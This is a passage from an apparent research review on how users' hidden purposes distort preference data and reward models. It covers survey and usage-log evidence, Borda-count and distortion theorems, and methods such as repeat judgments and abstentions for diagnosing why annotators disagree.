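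PRISM is unusually detailed, but it records participants' purposes only in general terms. A participant could say that she chose a response because it was factual, but she had no dedicated place to say that she chose it because she was about to see a mortgage adviser, though she might have mentioned this in her comments. PRISM also instructed the models to keep their responses to 50 words or fewer, so that length wouldn't sway the ratings and participants wouldn't get tired. This was sensible, but it prevented someone about to buy a house from choosing a long answer about mortgages.

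The choice of topics matters too. Kirk and colleagues asked each participant to hold two conversations about anything, two about something connected with their values and two about something controversial. They wanted to elicit disagreement about values, and they seem to have succeeded. Even when religious and irreligious participants asked the same question, such as whether God exists, they preferred different responses. Differing values are the more natural first explanation for disagreement on this question, though one person may also have wanted comfort and another an argument to test.

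Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed a different part of PRISM, the 1,500 answers people gave when asked to write instructions for an AI model. The answers averaged 40 words, so they show what came to mind first. One researcher coded each answer for the values it mentioned and noted whether the person wanted each one, rejected it or had mixed feelings about it.

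Truthfulness was the most popular value, with 49% of participants asking for it. No other value reached a quarter. Most of those who wanted truthfulness simply used words like "factual" or "accurate", but the ones who explained themselves had different things in mind:

- Some wanted the model to present all sides and leave the conclusion to them.
- Some wanted reliable sources or the consensus of experts.
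- A smaller group appealed to science or to methods such as peer review.
- Some wanted unpopular facts even where these offended people.

These requests can conflict. A response that gives only the expert consensus on a disputed question will please someone who trusts experts and annoy someone who wants to hear every side. Both could tell an annotation company that they prefer truthful answers and still choose different responses. Some of this disagreement plainly comes from differences in values or in whom people trust. Some could come from differences in purpose, since a student may need sources for an essay but not care about them when settling an argument at dinner. Answers of 40 words rarely give a reader enough information to distinguish these causes.

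People disagreed more openly about human-like behaviour. Of the 15% who mentioned it, 57% wanted it, 33% rejected it and 10% had mixed feelings. Those in favour often wanted warmth, humour or natural conversation, and some wanted emotional support. Those against wanted the model to be impersonal, and a few worried that it would replace human relationships. Again there are at least two possible explanations. People may have wanted different things because they had different purposes, such as seeking company or fixing a spreadsheet. They may also have had preferences that don't depend on purpose, since someone who finds a friendly machine creepy probably finds it creepy whatever she is doing.

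People's own conditional requests are a better sign that purpose matters. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that participants often separated what the model should do by default from what it should do on request. One wrote that it "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". Others wanted one manner for professional work and another for casual conversation or stories. People can't express such conditions in an ordinary choice between two responses. If this first participant preferred the colder response nine times and the warmer one once, during a role-play, a reward model without the context would learn only that they usually prefer cold responses.

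Kirk and colleagues had invited these distinctions, however. They asked participants how the model should adapt if they imagined it behaving differently in different contexts, and gave "professional assistance vs. storytelling" as an example. The answers therefore can't show how many people would have made such distinctions unprompted. In the same question, they asked for principles that should hold "no matter what task", which encouraged answers without such distinctions. The exceptions that some participants added for certain requests are slightly better evidence, because they went beyond the example given.

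The percentages also depend on who does the coding. When a second researcher independently coded a tenth of the answers, the two reached a weighted kappa of only 0.49, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. They differed most over broad categories such as helpfulness and customisation. Even trained readers sometimes disagree about what someone wants from AI after reading a written explanation of it.

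### Inferring purpose from usage logs

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to report, while logs record what they typed. The largest published study of chatbot logs is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from researchers at OpenAI and the economist David Deming. It drew on 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*. A language model sorted the messages so that no researcher had to read them.

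The sorting separated the topic of a message from what the user wanted done. "Asking" meant seeking information or advice, "doing" meant having ChatGPT produce something such as a letter or code, and "expressing" meant neither, as when someone shares a feeling. OpenAI gives the overall shares as 49% asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing. Deming reported on his blog, forklightning, that asking had reached 52% by July 2025.

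Topic and purpose overlapped only partly. About 90% of messages seeking information counted as asking, but technical help split evenly between asking and doing. Two programmers might paste in the same code and error message, one to learn why the code fails and the other to get a working version. They would disagree about whether an explanation was better than corrected code.

This is probably the best evidence in the logs that people have different purposes within one topic. But the two programmers could be put in different categories only because something in their messages revealed their purposes. The two people who ask how a mortgage works would both count as asking, and probably as seeking information. OpenAI's categories are far too broad to separate a two-minute meeting from a house purchase, and finer categories wouldn't help if the messages were identical.

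The classifier's input included up to ten earlier messages from the conversation, which would reveal the house purchase if the user had already mentioned it. It had no information about her job or education. Deming calls this kind of classification "an art rather than a science", partly because researchers rarely see the full context behind a query. The researchers checked the classifier against people's judgments of messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. According to a critical blog post, Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, the researchers used only 149 conversations for this check, and the human judges often disagreed with one another.

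Researchers who study logs therefore have to guess a user's purpose from the text, as annotators do, and their guesses are least reliable on underspecified prompts. A count of those prompts would be useful, but the published shares of asking and doing don't provide one.

The logs are better at showing how the mix of purposes changes. In mid-2024, about half of messages were related to work. A year later, 73% were unrelated to work. OpenAI (2026) has since turned the study into a regular series called Signals. *From asking to doing* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside it. Outside work, "asking" is still the largest category.

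Such shifts could change what a reward model learns even if nobody changes their mind. In the earlier mortgage example, each judge favours one answer by two points. If the share of judges with the meeting in mind rises from half to 70%, the short answer wins about 65% of the time instead of 50%, and a reward model would favour shorter answers as if people's tastes had changed. Preference data collected in 2024 may differ from data collected in 2026 for this reason alone, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

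Individual users also find more purposes for a chatbot over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed new users and found that after six months they had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first four weeks. This count is cumulative, so it can only rise, but the doubling makes it unlikely that most people come to ChatGPT with one fixed purpose.

A single conversation can also have several purposes. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the chat histories of 36 undergraduates in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* and noted that one exchange may meet academic, emotional and practical needs. A student who asks for help with an essay at 2 a.m. may want both an outline and reassurance. When a response missed the point, the students often rephrased their request or explained it. These follow-ups may reveal a purpose that the first prompt left out, which makes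 whole conversations more informative than the single prompts in most preference datasets.

All these figures cover only some users' messages. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, leaves out business accounts and the coding tool Codex, so it probably understates technical work. A separate paper also called *How people use ChatGPT* notes that outside researchers can't rerun the analysis with other categories. They can read WildChat, but its users chose to chat through a free research service and tend to be technically minded. The same paper estimates that WildChat overstates the share of programming by a factor of four to seven.

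### Matching answers to behaviour

A few studies of online services other than chatbots have linked users' survey answers about their purpose to logs of what they did on the same visit, so researchers don't have to guess the purpose from the text.

The best-known study is *Why We Read Wikipedia*, which Philipp Singer and colleagues published in 2017. In a short survey on Wikipedia's pages, they asked readers why they were reading the article that day, whether they wanted a quick fact, an overview or a deep understanding, and whether they already knew the subject. Almost 30,000 people answered, and the researchers matched their answers to Wikipedia's server logs.

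Readers' reasons included school assignments, news events and boredom. Bored readers moved quickly through long series of pages on different topics, while people reading for work or school spent longer on each article, often on a subject such as science. A reader who leaves an article quickly may have been bored or may have found the date she wanted in the first line, so a quick departure isn't a reliable sign of a bad article.

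This question gets much closer than a general one about motives to the information that preference data lacks. Someone who looks up mortgages for a quick fact and someone who wants a deep understanding can open the same article, and their survey answers would distinguish them. But they don't have to choose between a short version and a long one, because each can read as much as she likes. An encyclopedia can therefore serve both without any disagreement between them.

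In 2019, Rishabh Mehrotra and colleagues at Spotify studied music listeners' satisfaction as well as their purpose, using interviews, a survey inside the app and records of what listeners did on its home page. They asked listeners what they had come for and whether they were satisfied, then tried to predict satisfaction from behaviour. The predictions improved when the model took purpose into account, because the same action could be a sign of satisfaction under one purpose and not under another. To illustrate, a long time spent scrolling is a bad sign if a listener wanted background music for cooking, but may be a good sign if she wanted to discover new artists.

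If that holds for chatbots, developers who learn from users' behaviour as well as their explicit choices could misread that behaviour in the same way. A user may ask a follow-up question because the first answer failed or because it interested them. The two meanings would cancel out in an average over both kinds of user, as the mortgage judges' preferences did.

The Spotify result also supports a version of the fourth prediction, that models given the purpose should predict people's reactions better than models without it. The purpose came from the listeners rather than from the behaviour being modelled, which avoids the circularity that troubled earlier media research. However, the models predicted each listener's satisfaction with her own session, not which of two options she would choose or whether another listener would choose the same one.

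Neither team assigned people their purposes, so some of the difference in behaviour could come from age or taste. People who read Wikipedia for school are presumably younger on average than other readers, and people who look for new artists may care more about music. The same problem would arise if OpenAI added a question about purpose to the screen where ChatGPT users choose between two responses. Adding it would take little work and be well worth doing, but house buyers would still differ from people with meetings in income, age and experience with banks, and any of these could affect which answer they preferred.

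## Mathematical results on averaging over hidden purposes

When people's purposes are hidden, a reward model has to give each response a single score for all of them. Researchers have proved that, under simplified conditions, this score reflects how often a response wins comparisons, which can be quite different from how useful it is on average.

### A model of hidden context

For a fixed prompt, Siththaranjan and colleagues write a response's utility to a judge as *u*(*a*, *z*). The response is *a*, and *z* is the hidden context, meaning the judge's purpose and anything else that affects her judgment but is not an input to the reward model.

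Each judge chooses the response with the higher utility given her own *z*, and picks at random if the two are equal. Response *a* therefore beats response *b* with probability

$$p(a,b) = \Pr_z[u(a,z) > u(b,z)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr_z[u(a,z) = u(b,z)]$$

The formula has no separate term for mistakes, because they count as part of *z*.

Suppose there are three possible answers to the mortgage question, and purpose is the only hidden context. Sixty percent of the judges have a meeting in two minutes and want a quick answer, and the other 40% are buying a house and want to learn.

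| Purpose | Share of judges | Short answer | Medium answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer | 60% | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Learning | 40% | 0 | 6 | 10 |

The 60% of users with a meeting always prefer the shorter of two answers, and the 40% who are buying a house always prefer the longer, so the shorter answer wins every comparison by 60% to 40%.

### Why the scores follow a Borda count

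The Borda count is a voting rule that ranks each option by its average rate of winning against the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to choices with hidden context ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count.

1. If the scores predict fewer wins for a response than it really had, raising its score improves the fit. If they predict too many, lowering it does. At the best fit, the predicted wins of each response therefore add up to its actual wins:

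$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

2. The right-hand side, divided by the number of other responses, is the Borda count of *a*.

3. Now add ½ to both sides, as if each response had also tied with itself. Since *σ*(0) = ½, the left-hand side becomes *F*(*r*(*a*)), where *F*(*t*) is the sum of *σ*(*t* − *r*(*b*)) over all the responses. This is the same function for every response.

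4. *F* always rises as *t* rises, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

The equation in step 1 is much older than language models. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* traces it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Siththaranjan and colleagues later worked out its consequence for hidden context.

In the mortgage example, the short, medium and long answers have average win rates of 60%, 50% and 40%, and fitted scores of about 0.27, 0 and −0.27. These scores predict that the short answer beats the medium one 57% of the time and the long one 63% of the time, but the true figure is 60% in both cases. No set of scores could reproduce all three 60% splits. If the short answer's score gave it a 60% chance of beating the medium one, and the medium one's score gave it a 60% chance of beating the long one, the short answer would have a 69% chance of beating the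 long one.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that this kind of compromise is general. Training finds the scores whose predicted splits are closest to the observed ones, by a standard measure of distance between probabilities. If some set of scores can match the observed splits exactly, training finds such a set.

### Win rates and average utility

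A natural target for a single score is a response's expected utility, which is its average utility over all the judges. For the short answer, this is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.8.

| | Short answer | Medium answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Fitted score | 0.27 | 0 | −0.27 |
| Expected utility | 1.8 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

The fit ranks the answers in the reverse order of their expected utility. A system given each person's purpose could do better than any single answer by giving the short answer to people with a meeting and the long one to buyers, for an average utility of 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.8.

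The two orders differ because a comparison records which answer a judge prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda count equals its average percentile among the available responses across all hidden contexts. A buyer gains 10 points from getting the long answer instead of the short one, while someone in a hurry gains only 3 points from the short answer, but each answer gets the same credit for being that person's favourite.

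Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the two orders agree, so that the fit ranks responses by expected utility, if judges' differences from the average utility behave like independent random draws from the same well-behaved distribution for every response. This assumption describes some kinds of careless judging quite well, but it describes purpose poorly. The long mortgage answer's utility varies by 10 points between the two purposes and the short one's by only 3, so the distributions differ, and one rises when the other falls, so the draws aren't independent.

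The fit can go wrong even when most judges prefer the more useful answer, as an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows. Response A has a utility of 10 for 60% of judges and 0 for the rest. Response B has a utility of 3 for 90% and 1 for the rest, and response C has a utility of 2 for everyone. A has the highest expected utility (6, against 2.8 for B and 2 for C), and 60% of judges prefer it to each of the others. But 90% prefer B to C, which raises B's average win rate to 65%, compared with 60% for A, so the fit ranks B above A.

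### Why comparisons alone can't reveal the average

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of expected utilities from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

The proof needs only two responses and two equally common contexts. In the mortgage example, it compares two imaginary populations, each half buyers and half people in a hurry. In the first, the long answer is 3 points better than the short one for buyers and 1 point worse for people in a hurry, an average of 1 point better. In the second, it is 1 point better for buyers and 3 points worse for people in a hurry, an average of 1 point worse. In both populations, buyers choose the long answer and people in a hurry choose the short one, so the choices split 50–50. A method that uses only the choices must therefore give both populations the same scores, which will be wrong for at least one of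 them.

The same is true of the three answers in the table. If their utilities to buyers were 0, 1 and 2 instead of 0, 6 and 10, every comparison would still split 60–40, but the expected utilities would be 1.8, 1.6 and 0.8, and the fitted order would be correct. When purposes conflict, then, the fitted order may be right or wrong, and a developer can't tell which from the comparisons alone. A reward model that outputs a range of scores can flag responses that divide people, but the proof still applies to it. Extra information about the judges might overcome this limit, though whether it could reveal their purposes is a separate problem.

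Expected utility depends on the questionable assumption that 10 points to a buyer and 3 points to someone in a hurry are on the same scale. If the utilities for each purpose were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the averages would be 0.60, 0.64 and 0.40, and the medium answer would score highest. Giving each person the best answer for her purpose would still beat any single answer, with an average of 1. Conditioning on purpose can therefore be the best policy without anyone having to decide how much a buyer's needs matter compared with those of someone in a hurry.

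### How real data departs from the theorem

The Borda theorem assumes three conditions that real preference training does not meet: unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly from all the available responses, and a scoring function that can give any response any score.

If some responses appear in comparisons more often than others, the fit follows a weighted win rate, in which frequent opponents count for more. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) tested how often this could change the ranking of options, using 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys. They estimated how much different groups valued each option, then varied how often each option appeared in simulated comparisons. This could change the Borda order for 306 questions and the winner for 136. More data would not remove the effect, because the calculation already assumed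 unlimited comparisons.

Scoring functions are also restricted in practice, since one network has to score every response to every prompt. An unrestricted fit could never rank a response below one that every judge likes less, but *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a proof that a reward model that adds up weighted features of a response can.

The largest departure is probably in the number of responses people compare. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that only a small number of prompt-response pairs are compared with one another in language-model data. At the extreme, a prompt has just one compared pair, so the Borda count reduces to a vote between two responses and the fit ranks the majority's choice first. If 60% of judges prefer the short mortgage answer to the long one, the short answer's score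 will be higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, however much the buyers lose.

If only one person judges that pair, the data doesn't contain the 60% share. The reward model has to estimate it from similar prompts, such as questions about pensions or insurance where judges also chose between a short and a long answer. The estimate depends on the mix of purposes behind those prompts, which could be quite different from the mix behind this one.

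When several people do judge a pair, developers often keep only the majority's choice. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes majority voting as the standard way to combine their labels before training. A 60–40 split then produces the same label as unanimous agreement. If judges had compared every pair, training on majority labels would rank responses by the number of head-to-head votes they win, which is called the Copeland rule. For the mortgage answers, this again gives the order short, medium, long, but the labels no longer show that 40% of the judges disagreed each time.

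### How much average utility training can lose

The results so far show that the fitted order can be wrong. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much utility people could lose as a result. They define distortion as the average utility of the best possible single policy divided by the average utility of the policy that training produces, in the worst case over all populations. A policy can be one response or a random mixture of several. A distortion of 1 means that the trained policy always does as well as the best one, and a distortion of 2 means that people could get half the average utility that the best policy would give them.

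Gölz and colleagues assume that judges sometimes choose the response they like less. Each judge's utility *u* runs from 0 to 1, and she chooses *x* over *y* with probability *σ*(*β*(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*))). The larger *β* is, the more reliably she chooses the response that is better for her.

Mistakes of this kind help, because people make them more often when they don't care much. Suppose the mortgage judges follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the utilities in the table as their scores. People in a hurry prefer the short answer to the medium one by one point, so they choose it only 73% of the time. Buyers prefer the medium answer by six points and almost always choose it. The medium answer now beats the short one 56% of the time, and the fitted order becomes medium, short, long. This order is still wrong, but its top answer has an expected utility of 3.6 instead of 1.8, fairly close to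 the best possible 4.0.

However, the improvement is fragile. If more than about 63% of the answers in the comparison pool were long, the short answer would return to first place. Adding enough paraphrases of the same long answer would cause this.

Some loss is unavoidable. When each judge makes one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

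once there are many possible responses. In their proof, a small minority gets a utility of 1 from one special response and nothing from the others. The majority gets a little from every response except that one. With the right group sizes, every comparison splits 50–50, so nothing in the data identifies the special response, although it has the highest average utility.

If a judge would choose her least favourite response over her favourite 1% of the time, *β* is about 4.6 and this limit is about 2.34. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. The method looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average in head-to-head comparisons, instead of giving each response a score.

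Standard preference training (RLHF) has weaker guarantees. If nothing limits how far training can move the model from its starting point, the distortion is at most the square of the same expression, or about 5.5 in this example. Real training does limit how far the model moves, and the worst-case distortion can then grow exponentially with *β*. This happens when many comparisons involve a response that the model rarely produces, because the fit is then accurate for that response at the expense of the ones the model will choose between.

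These are worst cases, so they don't show how much utility an ordinary assistant loses. The results also apply outside training. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, used the same formula to rank whole models from the votes of people with many different tasks. So the top model might not be the most useful one on average.

Averaging can also favour a compromise. Shirali and colleagues imagine that a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average utility but, by a narrow margin, the highest average win rate. Someone might reasonably choose the compromise anyway, since fewer people would get a summary they can't use.

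### When averaging is good enough

Distortion compares a trained policy with the best policy that treats everyone alike, so it leaves out what a system could gain by treating people differently. In an example from *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026), two equally common types of user each get a utility of 1 from their favourite response and 0 from the other type's favourite. Every policy that ignores type has an average utility of ½, while a policy that gives each type its favourite has an average of 1.

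They also propose a training method that uses information about which groups a user belongs to. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing people of different ages, educational and technical backgrounds, and preferred writing styles. For the worst-served group, the best single policy would have been 7% more useful than what this method provided, and 36% more useful than what Nash learning provided when applied to everyone together. This is only indirect evidence about purpose, because the ratings came from a model and the groups describe kinds of people rather than occasions of use.

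One argument for averaging is that it needs no information about purpose and produces one model for everyone, which is simpler to build and test. Shirali and colleagues add that a single policy is necessary when a system can't tell types of user apart, and may be preferable when a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences.

A system that guesses the purpose behind the mortgage question and answers accordingly can also do worse than one that gives everyone the same answer. In the table, a wrong guess always gives the user an answer with no utility. If the system is equally accurate for both purposes, it has to be right more than 69% of the time to do better than giving everyone the long answer. But a developer who has only comparisons doesn't know that the long answer is the best one to give everyone. If training had settled on the short answer, which has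 an expected utility of 1.8, guessing the purpose at random would do better, with an expected utility of 2.9.

Averaging also does little harm when different purposes rarely reverse the order of responses, since any sensible average keeps an order that everyone shares. Brodkey and colleagues prove a version of this for their own method. When nearly everyone in a group shares a favourite response that the method is free to choose, the method's distortion for that group approaches 1, even if the members disagree about the other responses.

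An experiment by Shirali and colleagues suggests that averaging can sometimes work well despite strong disagreement. They relabelled a public dataset of chatbot conversations as if the labels came from three types of user, one preferring long text, one short and one medium-length. An ordinary reward model, trained without information about user type, matched the average of their preferences on 89.6% of test pairs. A language model trained directly on the same choices, without a separate reward model, matched it on only 67.4%.

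A developer's gain from knowing users' purposes therefore depends heavily on how often those purposes conflict. Suppose one prompt in twenty were like the mortgage question with judges who never make mistakes, and purpose made no difference to the other nineteen. Serving each purpose separately would then raise average utility by 4 points on that prompt, or 0.2 points per prompt overall.

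## Mathematical results on telling the causes of disagreement apart

Taking users' purposes into account helps a developer only where those purposes conflict, and conflicting purposes show up in a dataset as split votes. But judges also split when they have different tastes, when they choose at random, and when neither response seems better to them. The remedies differ because random choices average out with more data, while lasting differences between people may call for different responses to different people. If many judges have no preference, the developer may need to find out what the user wanted. Several recent proofs show which kinds of feedback can distinguish these causes.

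### What two-way comparisons encode

The usual preference dataset doesn't record who made each judgment. Pukdee and colleagues show that such data encodes one number about preferences for each prompt and pair of responses. If *P*(A, B) is the share of records in which A beat B, the number is

$$\frac{P(A,B)}{P(A,B)+P(B,A)}$$

If the short mortgage answer beats the long one in 600 records and loses in 400, the number is 60%.

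They also prove that a single set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce all these numbers exactly when the odds that A beats C equal the odds that A beats B multiplied by the odds that B beats C. The three 60–40 splits in the earlier mortgage example do not meet this condition.

Hidden purposes are only one possible cause of such a mismatch. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the formula may also fit badly when someone makes the winning response by editing the losing one. The formula can't be tested on a prompt with only one pair of responses, because some pair of scores will always match a single split.

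### Three explanations for an even split

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) examines what could cause annotators to split over a single pair of responses, A and B. In its model, each annotator has a stable type, which includes everything lasting about her that affects her judgment. She may prefer A, prefer B or have no strict preference. If she has no strict preference but the interface requires a choice, she picks either response with equal probability.

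Count a preference for A as +1, a preference for B as −1 and no preference as 0. Let *m* be one annotator's average over many imagined sittings with the same pair. Three quantities then describe the whole group:

- The average preference, *μ*, is the mean of *m* across annotators. The share who choose A is (1 + *μ*)/2.
- Persistent disagreement, *τ*, is the variance of *m* across annotators. It is zero if everyone has the same tendencies, even if each person's choices are erratic.
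- Missing preference, *α*, is the average probability that an annotator has no strict preference.

An ordinary vote reveals only *μ*. A 50–50 split means that *μ* is zero, which fits three very different groups equally well.

| Group | *μ* | *τ* | *α* | Same person changes her choice on repeat | Abstentions, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference is random each time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
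| Two fixed camps of equal size | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

Mixtures of these groups are possible too. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a given *μ* is compatible with every combination of *τ* and *α* that satisfies

$$0 \le \alpha \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

A 60–40 split, where *μ* is 0.2, is therefore consistent with any level of persistent disagreement from 0 to 0.96. It is also consistent with up to 80% of judgments reflecting no preference, with the other 20% all favouring the same response. More votes don't narrow these ranges. If two explanations predict the same votes, any rule that uses the votes to choose between them will be wrong at least half the time under one of them.

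### Asking the same person again

Repeated judgments by the same person identify persistent disagreement, meaning that enough of them would settle its value. The proof compares two rates. Two different annotators who judge the same pair disagree with probability

$$D_{\text{diff}} = \frac{1-\mu^2}{2}$$

One annotator who judges the pair twice disagrees with herself less often if she has a stable leaning:

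$$D_{\text{same}} = \frac{1-\mu^2-\tau}{2}$$

Subtracting the second from the first leaves *τ*/2, so

$$\tau = 2\,(D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}})$$

Suppose two different people disagree 45% of the time, and the same person disagrees with herself 30% of the time when asked again. Persistent disagreement is then 2 × (0.45 − 0.30) = 0.30. Lasting differences between people account for 15 of the 45 percentage points, or a third of the disagreement between them. The other two thirds would remain even if everyone had the same tendencies.

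The formula assumes that an annotator's choices in the two sittings are independent given her type. If she remembers her first choice and repeats it to seem consistent, *D*<sub>same</sub> will be too low and the estimate of persistent disagreement will be too high. A habit of picking whichever response comes first would also look like a stable preference. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a sensible precaution, used when annotators rated how similar two responses were. They saw the pair again after a long delay, with the order reversed.

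Measuring persistent disagreement separately for each pair would take a lot of data. Saravanan and colleagues consider a developer who sorts pairs by whether *τ* and *α* exceed chosen thresholds. If both quantities are at least 0.1 away from their thresholds, the researchers' bounds require about 15,300 repeats and 61,300 ordinary votes to guarantee the right classification of one pair with 95% probability. The bounds are conservative, but no company will collect anything close to that much data for one question about mortgages.

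The gap formula also holds for averages over many pairs, so a study with a few judges on each of several hundred pairs can estimate how much disagreement is persistent overall, even if it can't identify the pairs responsible. With small panels, an estimate that squares the observed margin of votes is biased. When five people judge an evenly split pair, it is 0.2 too low on average, but a simple correction removes this bias.

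### Letting annotators abstain

Repeats can't distinguish an annotator whose preference keeps changing from one who has no preference and tosses a coin, but an option to abstain can. The share who abstain is *α*, and the difference between the shares who choose A and B is *μ*. Abstentions don't identify *τ*, because neither two fixed camps nor a group with random preferences would ever abstain. Determining all three quantities therefore takes both repeats and an abstain option.

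Saravanan and colleagues checked this in a simulation with three kinds of pair, each needing a different remedy: averaging out noise, serving people differently, or asking for more information. All three kinds had the same vote splits, so a rule that used only the votes did about as well as guessing. A rule that used both richer kinds of feedback reliably chose the right remedy. The simulated annotators followed the model exactly, so the result confirms that the method works under its assumptions but does not show that real annotators satisfy them.

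One doubtful assumption is that annotators with no preference choose as if by flipping a fair coin. Suppose 40% of annotators have no preference and always pick the longer response when forced to choose, while the other 60% are split evenly between the two responses. The longer response then wins 70% of the votes, even though people with a preference are evenly divided. Repeating the questions would add to the confusion, since the annotators without a preference would consistently pick the longer response and look like a camp that loves long answers. An option to abstain would help a lot, provided that people use it.

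People also abstain for different reasons. One annotator may think the two mortgage answers are equally good, while another thinks the choice depends on what the user needs. Saravanan and colleagues show that offering separate options for "equally good" and "can't compare" identifies the share of each. The "can't compare" share would be a useful warning that a prompt is underspecified, but it would miss annotators who assume one purpose without noticing others, and they may well be the majority.

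### What annotator identity adds

Repeat judgments require people to do the same work twice, but Shirali and colleagues show how to get similar information from a dataset that links any two judgments by the same person, even on different prompts. They also prove that standard estimation methods can't recover the variation in people's preferences from anonymous choices.

Their method trains a model to predict how one person's choices on two pairs go together. It then asks the model about an imaginary repeat, in which the person sees the same pair twice. Let *J*₁ be the predicted probability that she chooses B both times, and *J*₂ the probability that she chooses B and then A. The probability that she chooses B on any one occasion is *J*₁ + *J*₂, and the key quantity is

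$$J_1 - (J_1+J_2)^2$$

This is zero if her first choice doesn't help predict her second. It equals *τ*/4 in the gap formula, so with persistent disagreement of 0.30 it would be 0.075. Shirali and colleagues convert it into a variance on the utility scale, which they use to correct training towards the average utility. The correction is approximate, and the accuracy of the imaginary repeat depends on how well the model generalises from other pairs.

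With richer information about annotators, the policy with the highest average utility can be recovered exactly. Shirali and colleagues prove that training only on unanimous judgments, with suitably rescaled scores, does this when one person of each type judges every pair, the types are equally common, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

The mortgage example shows why mistakes reveal whose preference is stronger. People with a meeting prefer the short answer by 3 points, so they choose the long one by mistake about 5% of the time. Buyers prefer the long answer by 10 points and almost never choose the short one. When one person from each group judges the pair and the two agree, they choose the long answer about 1,100 times out of 1,101.

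The drawback is that the two would agree on only about 5% of such pairs, and the method discards the rest. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, every method in a broad class must discard the disagreements to recover the best policy. In their experiment on text length, training on unanimous labels raised the reward model's agreement with the average preference from 89.6% to 93.9%.

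Knowing who made each judgment doesn't always help in practice. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) reports a test on simulated personas in which a method that ignored identity estimated their average preference better than one that used identity to model individual differences. But a good estimate of the average doesn't explain why people disagree.

### What a third response adds

Another option is to show each annotator three responses and ask for her favourite. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) studies a simplified model in which each person gives her own weight to each feature of a response, such as length or style. If half the people have one set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights, every pair of responses splits 50–50, however strong the weights are. Two-way choices therefore can't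 reveal the weights if each person makes only one choice, even with infinitely many people.

Opposed groups can also hide behind a lopsided vote. In the original mortgage example, 60% of judges always prefer the shorter answer and 40% the longer, so every pair splits 60–40. The splits would be identical if 20% always preferred the shorter answer and 80% picked at random. But the two populations would choose differently among all three answers:

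| Population | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% prefer shorter, 40% prefer longer | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| 20% prefer shorter, 80% pick at random | 47% | 27% | 27% |

The medium answer is nobody's favourite in the first population, and only random choosers pick it in the second.

Chidambaram and colleagues apply a 2012 theorem by the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues. Under this theorem, one choice among three options from each person is enough to identify the whole distribution of weights. The theorem assumes an unlimited number of people, responses that vary enough in their features, and weights that don't depend on the prompt or the responses. The last assumption is reasonable for taste but not for purpose, because an annotator may imagine a house purchase when reading a question about mortgages and will probably imagine homework when reading one about fractions.

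They tested the idea on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice. For the two opposed personalities, models trained on two-way choices predicted held-out choices with 52% and 55% accuracy. Models trained on three-way choices reached 58% for both, and models trained with the users' true personalities reached 76% and 77%. A third response therefore helped, but the theorem assumes unlimited data, and with the data available, accuracy stayed 18 to 19 points below that of models trained with the true personalities.

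Two-way choices can be enough to tell groups apart if the population has a simple structure. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, prove that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry groups is identifiable except in a negligible set of special cases, such as when the groups' preferences are exactly opposed. According to the survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), the result holds when people compare every pair among at least five responses. Few prompts in preference datasets come close to meeting this condition.

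A developer can also learn one person's weights from many two-way choices. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that the number of choices needed grows with the number of features, which is very large for realistic reward models. The person's weights also have to stay the same throughout, and they may not if the person's purpose changes.

### How purpose would appear in these measurements

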